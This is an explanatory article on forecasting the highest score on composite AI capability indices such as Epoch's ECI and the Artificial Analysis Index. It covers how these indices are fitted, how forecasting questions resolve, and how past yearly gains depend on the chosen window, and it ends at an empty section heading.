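# Forecasting the top score on composite AI capability indices one year ahead

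## What is being forecast

A composite AI capability index gives each AI model a single score, computed from its results on many separate tests. Readers can use the index to compare models from different companies and years on one scale. Forecasters try to predict the highest score any model will have on a fixed date, usually the last day of the year, as a summary of how capable the best systems will be by then. Two widely used indices are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AA Index) from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models.

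A composite index combines benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a model's score is the share it solves. A single benchmark becomes less useful as top scores approach its maximum. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, expected the best score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 before 2027 to be 96.5%, with a range of 94.4% to 98.3%. A score that high leaves little room to measure further improvement. A composite index stays useful longer because it spans easy and hard tests, and its publisher can add harder ones.

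Epoch AI fits the ECI statistically and sets its scale, which has no maximum, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single ECI score has no meaning on its own, but by Epoch's rough comparison, a gain of 5 points matched about one doubling of the METR time horizon when the index launched. That horizon, measured by the research organisation METR, is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes with 50% success. Artificial Analysis instead computes its index as a weighted average, in which HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 exam questions, counts for 10%. The two indices use different units. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the AA Index in November 2026 with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, while the older Claude Fable 5 has an ECI score of about 162.

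### The top score as a running maximum

The frontier score on a given date is the highest index score of any model released up to that date. On 31 December 2025 the ECI frontier score was 155.07, which belonged to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, in the table that Epoch AI drew up from its data of 1 September 2026. If s is a model's score and r its release date, the frontier score F on date t is

F(t) = max { s : r ≤ t }

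Mathematicians call this a running maximum. A new model either beats the best score so far, in which case F jumps, or fails to beat it, in which case F stays where it was. A weak release cannot pull it down. A score that raises the frontier is a record, and a graph of F over time is a staircase with a step at each record. A few large releases from the spring and summer of 2026, with scores from Epoch's September table, show the mechanism:

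| Model | Release date (2026) | ECI score | Frontier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.71 | 161.71 (record) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.73 | 161.71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.48 | 162.48 (record) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.06 | 162.48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.59 | 162.48 |

The top score rises at irregular intervals and by irregular amounts. GPT-4 had the highest score for almost a year after March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by a third of a point. In September 2024 o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, raised the top score by 6.6 points in a day.

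The yearly gain is the frontier score on a date minus the frontier score twelve months earlier. For the calendar year 2025 it was 155.07 − 142.67, or 12.4 points. A forecaster can start from a base rate, the distribution of past outcomes of the same kind, before considering anything special about the coming year. Here the base rate comes from the yearly gains of 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025. This is a very small sample, but it is enough to show that a gain of 2 or 40 points would be unusual.

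The resolution date is the date of the score that settles the question, for instance 31 December 2026. Because the frontier score is a running maximum, its value on that date will be the larger of today's frontier score and the best score among models still to come. A forecaster therefore has to estimate only how well the new models will score, and nearly all the uncertainty is about whether, and by how much, they will beat the present record.

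The current record is a floor for next year's top score, but that floor can shift a little. Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.06 in the September 2026 table. The record can therefore fall from one edition of the scores to the next, though never within a single edition.

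### The 2026 question on the Epoch index

The main example below is the ECI question from the AI 2026 Forecasting Survey. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and a newsletter on AI, created the survey with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The survey closed on 25 January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The 2025 survey covered five single benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports, but no composite index, so the ECI question has no direct predecessor in the series.

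The same question runs on Manifold, a prediction market where people trade in play money and the price of an answer serves as its probability. The market, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, resolves to the highest ECI score that Epoch reports as of 31 December 2026. Traders choose among eight buckets, from "below 155" to "185 and above", with five-point buckets in between. Each bucket includes its lower edge, so a score of 170.0 falls in 170–175. If Epoch's comparison with the METR time horizon still holds, five points correspond to about one doubling of that horizon.

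Epoch was likely to change the index during the year, and it did. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that seven newly tracked benchmarks now feed the ECI, which had 37 when the question opened. Under the question's rules, if Epoch revises its method, rescales the scores or changes the set of benchmarks, the judge uses the most recent official scores at year-end, not the edition forecasters saw when they answered. The judge may adjust the scores to be comparable with the old ones, or declare the question ambiguous and leave it without an answer, only if the meaning of the scores changes.

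A pure change of scale would be easy to undo. If Epoch moved its two fixed points from 130 and 150 to 100 and 200, five new points would equal one old point, and a new score of 300 would convert to 170. Scores could not be converted this way after a change in what the tests measure, so the judge would have to use discretion. Epoch reserves the right to revisit the fixed points, but its rough plan, in the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, was to keep them as it added benchmarks, which makes a case requiring discretion less likely.

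Late releases are a more practical worry, because Epoch publishes an ECI score only for models with at least four benchmark results. A model released in the last days of December may therefore have no score on the 31st. Something similar happened in 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro came out on 11 December, and a broader Manifold question on AI in 2026 listed the leader's ECI score as 154 on 18 December, but Epoch's later table has GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.07. For the 2026 question, the judge may include a model that was released in 2026 but scored after year-end, if the delay gave it no unfair advantage. For example, its scaffolding (the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps) should have been available in 2026.

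The ECI question's rules use the word "may" and set no waiting period. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* has firmer rules, which count any model released by 31 August 2026 and allow two months for METR to measure it. Anyone forecasting the ECI question has to guess both whether a strong model will arrive late and how the judge will treat it.

The rules allow models to use tools and scaffolding. If test material leaked into a model's training data and substantially raised its performance, the judge can adjust or disqualify the score. The rules also restrict PASS@k, a technique in which a program automatically grades k attempts at a problem and keeps the best one. A model that solves a problem on 30% of independent tries has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five. The judge rejects PASS@k results when people taking the same test would get no such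 help.

The cost-parity rule is the most elaborate. An AI system may not use more computing power than the wages of a person doing the same task equally well would buy. To estimate that budget, the judge ranks a benchmark's questions by what it would cost to have people solve them. If the AI solves X% of the questions, the judge adds up the human cost of the cheapest X%, then adds the cost of the most expensive question in that group once for every question the AI failed.

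For example, a test might have ten questions, six of which would cost $20 each in human wages, two $50 each and two $200 each. If an AI solves any eight, its cost limit is based on the cheapest eight, which cost $220 together. Each of the two failures adds $50, the cost of the most expensive of those eight, so the AI's run on the whole test must cost no more than $320.

These rules suit a single benchmark better than an index. The same conditions on which systems count open the rules of Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*, a question about one benchmark from the same survey, so they look like a common template. For the ECI, the limits on PASS@k apply to each underlying benchmark separately. If one result on one of several dozen benchmarks broke a rule, the judge would have to refit the index without it or estimate how many points to deduct, and the rules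 prescribe neither. The published number will probably stand unless the breach is flagrant.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes the final judgment. He also decided how questions resolved in the 2025 survey and chose its scoring method, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous on its leaderboard.

### Score, leader and date questions

The ECI question is a score question, so its answer is a number, regardless of who achieves it. The answer to a leader question is a company's name, and the answer to a date question is a calendar date. All three types can draw on the same table of results, but answering them requires different knowledge.

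Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, runs two matching questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) offers seven ranges, from under 40% to 75% or more. *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) offers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, any Chinese organisation, or another. Both will be settled by the Center for AI Safety's dashboard as of about 5 p.m. Eastern Time that day. When they opened, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was in first place with 38.3%. Only the second question needs a rule for ties (the model that reached the score first wins), since a tie doesn't change the highest score.

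Someone can have a good idea of next year's top score and almost no idea who will hold it. On the ECI, Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 by 0.77 points. This barely changed the top score, but it moved the lead from OpenAI to Anthropic. The difference was well within the measurement error, as Epoch's 90% intervals overlap almost completely, from 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In December 2024, o1 raised the top score by 6 points, and OpenAI stayed in the lead.

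Date questions are closely related to score questions. Metaculus has long-running date questions on general AI, such as when someone will devise, test and announce the first "weakly general" system. For an index, a date question is about the first day the frontier score reaches some threshold. Because the frontier score is a running maximum, it is at least 170 on 31 December exactly when it first reached 170 on or before that day, so the two events must have the same probability.

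Some markets use this by splitting a score question into thresholds. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has a separate answer for each of 18 thresholds between 6 and 50 hours, so a result of 11 hours would settle "over 6", "over 8" and "over 10" as yes. At one point its traders put 53% on more than 20 hours and 45% on more than 21, which implies an 8% chance of a result between the two. That market can also settle a threshold as soon as a model passes it. Early settlement would be risky on the ECI, because Gemini 3 Pro was above 153.5 in one edition of Epoch's scores and below it in a later one.

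Questions about scores on other measures follow the same pattern. Metaculus asked what the highest AA Index score would be on 31 August 2026, and 109 forecasters answered. Another Metaculus question, *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, covered several measures with a deadline at the end of August, including ARC-AGI-2, the computer-use test OSWorld Verified and another composite, the Vals Index. It also covered the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but Metaculus annulled that part, so the forecasts on it never got an answer.

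## How the indices turn many tests into one number

Most AI models have scores on only some tests. When researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the method behind the ECI, they had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of all possible combinations. A simple average of these scores would favour models tested mostly on easy tests. Epoch avoids this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together. Artificial Analysis runs one fixed set of tests itself, so it can calculate a weighted average.

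### The curve behind an ECI score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles item response theory. Educational testers developed that theory to compare students who had sat different exams. The expected score of model m on benchmark b, as a share between 0 and 1, is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

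Here C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI score, and D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark on the same scale. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The expected score approaches 100% as capability increases and 0% as it decreases.

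Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. As a model's ECI score goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

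Slopes differ because some tests have questions of very similar difficulty and others mix easy and hard ones. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, similar questions make a test very sensitive within a narrow range of capability and nearly useless outside it. At an ECI of 162, close to the score of Claude Fable 5, the formula gives 97% on ARC-AGI and 79% on WeirdML. Another five ECI points would add 2 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 6 on WeirdML, so WeirdML is now better for measuring further progress at the top.

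### Linking models that took different tests

Suppose models P and Q both take an easy test, on which P scores 27% and Q scores 73%. Q also takes a hard test and scores 27%. A third model, R, takes only the hard test and scores 50%. P and Q are the fixed points of the scale, at 130 and 150. (All these numbers are invented.)

Rearranging the formula gives α(C − D) = ln(score / (1 − score)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. The log-odds are about −1 for a score of 27% and about +1 for a score of 73%. P and Q are therefore 2 units apart in log-odds on the easy test. They are 20 points apart in capability, so the slope is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1. The test's difficulty is halfway between their capabilities, at 140.

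Q took both tests, so its results place them on the same scale. If the hard test also has a slope of 0.1, Q's log-odds of −1 on it mean that the test's difficulty is 160, 10 points above Q's capability. R scored 50% on that test, so R's capability is also 160. R never took the easy test, but the formula predicts that it would score 88%.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Simple average | Fitted score |
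|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27% | not taken | 27% | 130 |
| Q | 73% | 27% | 50% | 150 |
| R | not taken | 50% | 50% | 160 |

A simple average ranks Q and R equally, while the fit puts R 10 points ahead. That lead depends on the slope of the hard test, which can't be determined from these few results. If the slope were 0.2, the hard test's difficulty and R's score would both be 155.

In the real data, results from other models help determine the slope. They help least on the newest tests, where most models score near zero and the curve is almost flat. Ho and colleagues think this causes their fit to somewhat overestimate the difficulty of those tests. Much of a strong new model's ECI score depends on hard tests, so any error in the difficulty of a hard test affects the scores at the top of the ranking.

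In the original version of Epoch's fit, a program adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The data alone can't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes.

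The scale of an index is arbitrary until two values are fixed. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch instead stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 get fixed scores.

### Intervals and eligibility

Epoch has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. A model's published ECI score is the average of the plausible values for its capability, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values. The fit does not use release dates, developers or computing power, so the ECI's rise over time comes from the test results and not from an assumption that newer models are better.

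The two fixed models have no uncertainty by construction, and every other model's interval is for its position relative to them. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, o1 has an interval of 140.9 to 143.7, less than half as wide as Claude Fable 5's. This is probably because o1 scores between the two fixed models, while Claude Fable 5 scores well above both.

The Bayesian fit also estimates how noisy each test is. Noise shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%, but the curve flattens faster, so the implied ECI becomes less certain. On a hypothetical test with a slope of 0.1 and a typical error of 10 percentage points in the middle of its range, that error shifts the implied ECI by about 4 points for a model expected to score 50%. For a model expected to score 98%, the typical error is under 3 percentage points but shifts the implied ECI by about 14 points. A nearly perfect score therefore has little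 influence on a model's ECI, although nobody at Epoch sets the weights by hand.

For the same reason, the four-result minimum is stricter than it sounds. Epoch AI's technical rules require at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalisation, though a model that qualifies keeps all its other scores too. A very strong model could therefore have a dozen results but no ECI score if it had nearly solved the easier tests and failed the hardest ones.

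Many models can also run at several settings, such as more or less time to reason. Epoch used to score each setting separately. It now takes each model's strongest result across all settings, according to the news site Aigazine's *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method*. The top score therefore reflects the best a model can do, regardless of running cost. The rule also slightly favors models that Epoch has tested at many settings, because the best of several noisy results tends to be a little too high.

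### The weighted average behind the AA Index

Version 5.0.1 of the AA Index combines nine tests in four categories, each weighted 25%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The index requires no statistical fit across models.

| Category | Test | Content | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 tasks from simulated business projects | 15% |
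| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
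| Science | CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) | 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 questions of fact | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 exam questions | 10% |

Each test result is a share between 0 and 1. The index multiplies each result by its percentage weight and adds them up, giving a score from 0 to 100. AA-Omniscience counts in two parts, 10% for correct answers and 5% for avoiding made-up ones.

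AA-Briefcase reports an Elo rating, as used in chess, which must be converted to a percentage before it can enter the index. AI judges compare two models' work on the same task, and the ratings depend on the wins and losses and on how many checklist items each model met. Artificial Analysis converts a rating of 500 or less to 0% and one of 2,500 or more to 100%, and scales ratings in between linearly. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting has a rating of 1,000 by definition, which converts to 25% and contributes 3.75 points to its index score. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 index points.

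Elo-style ratings normally change as new competitors arrive. Artificial Analysis prevents this by freezing a model's rating when it adds the model to its index. Epoch avoids the problem by leaving Elo-style benchmarks out of the ECI.

Some index scores are provisional. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language models, copies their totals from the Artificial Analysis pages and notes that a page may show an estimate while an independent evaluation is pending. A forecaster who records the top score soon after a release should check whether it is an estimate.

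The weights are a judgement about what matters. Artificial Analysis's *Capability Indexes Methodology* also describes an Engineering Index that draws on many of the same tests but gives 30% to engineering questions from AA-Omniscience and 20% to HLE-Diamond. The same test results could therefore put a model ahead on one index and behind on the other.

Epoch sets no weights, but its choice of tests has a similar effect. If Epoch split one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered them separately, that benchmark would count about twice as much. The general ECI also includes almost no cybersecurity tests, and Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. A model much better than its rivals at hacking alone would gain little on the general index.

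### What one point means

One point on the AA Index is one percentage point of the weighted average. A model can gain a point by answering 100 more of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, completing about seven more of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, or improving slightly on several tests. The maximum is 100, and as scores approach it, further points have to come from the tasks that models still fail.

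One additional point on the ECI corresponds to a small improvement on every test. It multiplies a model's expected odds of success by e^α, where α varies by test, so the odds rise by 8% on WeirdML and 23% on ARC-AGI. A model that scores 50% would gain 2 percentage points on WeirdML or 5 on ARC-AGI. A model that scores 97% on ARC-AGI would gain about half a percentage point.

Epoch describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ points. The objection is sound, because the logistic curve is a convenient choice and a differently shaped curve would place the same models at different distances from one another. This matters little to someone forecasting the published score, but a steady rise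 in the ECI doesn't prove that AI systems are becoming more useful at a steady rate.

At launch, Epoch compared 5 ECI points with one doubling of METR's time horizon, which gives the points a more concrete meaning. The comparison was not circular, because METR's tests were not inputs to the ECI at the time, as Epoch's team noted in the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

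The figure can be checked against the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to METR's data:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is capability on the paper's original scale. The horizon doubles when C rises by ln 2 ÷ 3.69, or 0.19 units. The paper puts GPT-5 at 2.65 and the two 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and 1.97. Setting GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet equal to 20 ECI points makes a doubling worth 4.5 points with the earlier version and 5.5 with the later one. The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but two quantities that both rise over the years will correlate strongly even if they are otherwise unrelated.

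Comparing rates of growth is a harder test. Since September 2024 the ECI frontier score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At 5 points per doubling, the time horizon should have doubled every 4.3 months. This agrees well with METR, which found signs that the doubling time fell from 7 months to 4 in 2024. Before September 2024 the ECI rose by about 8 points a year, which implies a doubling every 7.5 months, close to METR's earlier figure of 7.

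Another estimate fits less well. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on the ECI nearly doubled in pace after April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by only 40%. If that is right, each doubling of the horizon now corresponds to 6 to 7 ECI points, about a third more than before. Five points per doubling is still a reasonable approximation, but the true figure could be anywhere from 4.5 to 7. These comparisons rely on METR measurements from before 2026 and may not hold for the newest models.

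### One capability or several

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, which is meant to measure a broad ability that helps with many tasks. The comparison makes sense only if models that do well on one test also do well on others, and they mostly do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was almost as high for tests from different categories (0.68) as for tests from the same category (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that these figures overstate the agreement somewhat, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

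Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for additional dimensions. This technique finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then repeats the search on the remaining variation. The main component captured about half the variation, and the tests that contributed most to it all had positive weights, as we would expect of a measure of general capability.

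The next component, which Epoch's analyst called "Claudiness", was barely distinguishable from noise but had a clear pattern. It gave positive weight to tests in which models act as agents, such as by operating a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

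Individual tests show the same specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the programming test SWE-bench Verified than Ho and colleagues predicted from its overall capability, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Even so, the single number predicted most results well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

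Epoch's analyst offers two explanations for why a single component dominates. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Both worlds would produce similar test scores. The analyst takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

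The difference matters for forecasts because a single research advance could raise the whole index in a deep world, while in a contingent world the index keeps rising only while developers have the resources to work on every skill it tests.

Newer studies of results from Artificial Analysis have used factor analysis, a related technique that separates what tests have in common from what is specific to each. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 96 model configurations with complete results on twelve benchmarks and found that the main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests shared.

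Zhu then asked how much of the main factor reflects newer models being better at everything. Release date alone explained about half of the factor's variation. After Zhu removed the effect of release dates from every test, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, and its 95% interval includes zero.

Zhu also predicted results on four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use from results on the other tests. A single average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, but the single average did better with methods based on decision trees. Using one number therefore loses a little information.

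*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against a single factor, from a different group of models. It analyses more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models. A structure with one general factor and a specific factor for each benchmark fitted the data better than the general factor alone. It also predicted held-out answers more accurately, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the entries are modified copies of the same few models, so the finding may not carry over to the best commercial systems.

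The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu cites earlier studies that found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60. Even separate factors tend to be correlated. In the three-factor study, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews, comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

Adding dimensions also creates problems. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the ECI with four separate abilities, and four of its ten runs reached a different solution from the other six. The alternative solution moved the dates at which AI would overtake various groups of people by months or years.

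A single dimension of capability is a good approximation for forecasting the top score, because models released a year apart differ mostly in general capability. It is less reliable for ranking models released in the same month. A specialised model can lead several benchmarks without setting an ECI record. Epoch gives the example of a model that has a general score of 155 but performs on mathematics tests like a model with an ECI of 160.

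### Tuning models to the tests

A developer can raise a model's scores without making it more capable in general, for instance by training it heavily on problems that resemble those in a well-known benchmark. Developers can also publish only their best results. Both practices would make an index overstate progress.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* addresses selective publication well: Epoch runs some tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether or not they are flattering. Epoch has no comparable answer on tuning to benchmarks, and concedes that the ECI inherits this weakness from them and may overestimate some models. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, tune more aggressively. The ECI may therefore understate how far those models trail the best closed ones.

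Combining many tests limits the damage from tuning to any one of them. Suppose a model has ten ECI results, all around 50%, on tests with a slope of 0.1 and equal noise. Training that raised one result to 73% would raise the model's ECI score by about 1 point. The same gain of 23 percentage points on HLE-Diamond would add 2.3 points to a model's AA Index score. An extra ECI point hardly matters to a forecast of the yearly gain, but Claude Fable 5 took the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by less than 1 point.

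Secret test questions offer better protection. Artificial Analysis uses a private set of tasks for AutomationBench-AA, so developers can't train on them directly. They can still train on similar tasks, and AutomationBench-AA counts for only 5% of the index.

Tuning to many tests at once is a bigger concern for forecasters, because it could make the whole index rise faster while barely changing the ranking. Zhu reports a similar effect in a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks suspected of leaking into training data barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998), but it changed the index by 0.49 log points a year. A forecast of the top score has to include gains from such tuning, since the 2026 question will probably be settled by the published number.

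## How much the top score has gained in past years

The top ECI score rose from 126 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026. Most of that rise appears in one edition of the scores, Epoch AI's September 2026 table. The records below start with GPT-4, which Epoch considers the first true frontier model in its standard data. The last three rows come from Epoch's later posts on individual models, which give scores only as whole numbers.

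| Release date | Model | ECI score | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.19 | (start) |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.51 | 0.32 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.61 | 1.10 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.80 | 1.19 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | 1.20 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 6.64 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | 6.03 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 1.96 |
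| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.06 | 2.43 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 2.49 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 2.77 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 2.01 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 1.15 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 2.33 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 3.16 |
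| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 0.77 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | about 4.5 |
| about 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | about 7 |
| about 18 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 174 | level |

The top score rose 36.3 points in 17 steps from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. The median step was 2 points, but o1-mini and o1 together added 12.7 points, more than a third of the total, within 14 weeks. The top score had barely moved before those two models. By Epoch AI's count, o1 led for a little over three months, the longest lead since GPT-4's year at the top.

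The rows after June 2026 are less complete. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had set the standard shortly before Claude Fable 5.2 arrived, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. If one of them scored between 167 and 174, the 7-point step was two smaller ones. Claude Fable 5.1 may also be a missing record. Artificial Analysis (2026) covered it in an article dated 1 September, two days before GPT-6 Astra came out. Adding such records would change the number of steps but not the gain for the year.

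Even the older rows of the table change between editions. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported an ECI score of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and a higher score for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the September table, Claude Fable 5 has 162.48 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 161.06, so GPT-5.6 Sol no longer counts as a record.

### Yearly gains and where the year ends

Each yearly gain below covers the 12 months ending on 31 December, as in the 2026 question, or on 31 August, just before Epoch's September data.

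| Window | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year ending 31 August | 3.8 | 20.0 | 12.5 |
| Year ending 31 December | 16.5 | 12.4 | 18.9 (to mid-November) |

The last figure is the 174 in Epoch's November posts minus GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.07 in the September table, so it mixes two editions. Re-estimation between editions could account for a point or two of the gain. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 159 in The Decoder's July report and 161.59 in the September table.

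A forecaster would get different base rates from the two rows, even though both cover nearly the same releases. Gains for calendar years average 15.9 points with a standard deviation of 3.3, so they look fairly steady. Gains for years ending in August average 12.1 points with a standard deviation of 8.1, so a gain of 4 or 20 points would seem ordinary.

Dividing the record list at the end of each August and each December shows where the difference comes from.

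| Period | Points gained | Records |
|---|---|---|
| September–December 2023 | 0 | none |
| January–August 2024 | 3.81 | 4 |
| September–December 2024 | 12.67 | 2 (o1-mini and o1) |
| January–August 2025 | 7.33 | 4 |
| September–December 2025 | 5.07 | 3 |
| January–August 2026 | 7.41 | 4 |
| September to mid-November 2026 | about 11.5 | at least 2 |

Each yearly gain is the sum of two neighbouring rows. The top score rose 12.67 points with o1-mini and o1. Adding the slow months before them gives a gain of 16.5 points for calendar 2024, while adding the faster months after them gives 20.0 for the year to August 2025. Whichever year includes the 12.67 points looks exceptional, and the other year's gain is smaller without them.

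Shifting the end date slightly can matter just as much. The gain for the year ending 11 September 2025 was 20.0 points. For the year ending one day later it was 13.4, although no new model had come out, because the starting value had jumped from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 to o1-mini's 136.64. Similarly, if calendar years ended on 15 December, 2025 would look faster than 2024, because o1's release on 17 December 2024 would fall in the later year. The gains would be 10.5 points for 2024 and 18.4 for 2025, instead of 16.5 and 12.4.

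The most recent August window has the same weakness, because it ends three days before GPT-6 Astra was released. Extending it to 3 September 2026 would raise the gain from 12.5 points to about 17, though that figure would again mix editions of the index.

The 20-point gain in the year to August 2025 follows from how Epoch AI sets the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record on 31 August 2024 and GPT-5 held it on 31 August 2025, and Epoch fixes their scores at 130 and 150. The gain will be exactly 20 points in every edition that uses those fixed scores, as long as the same two models hold the record on those dates. Epoch points out that the absolute size of a slope on the ECI has no meaning, but a change in the slope does indicate faster or slower progress. Compared with the year to August 2025, the year to August 2026 brought 62% as much progress and the year to August 2024 brought 19% as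 much.

#### Why more windows do not mean more evidence

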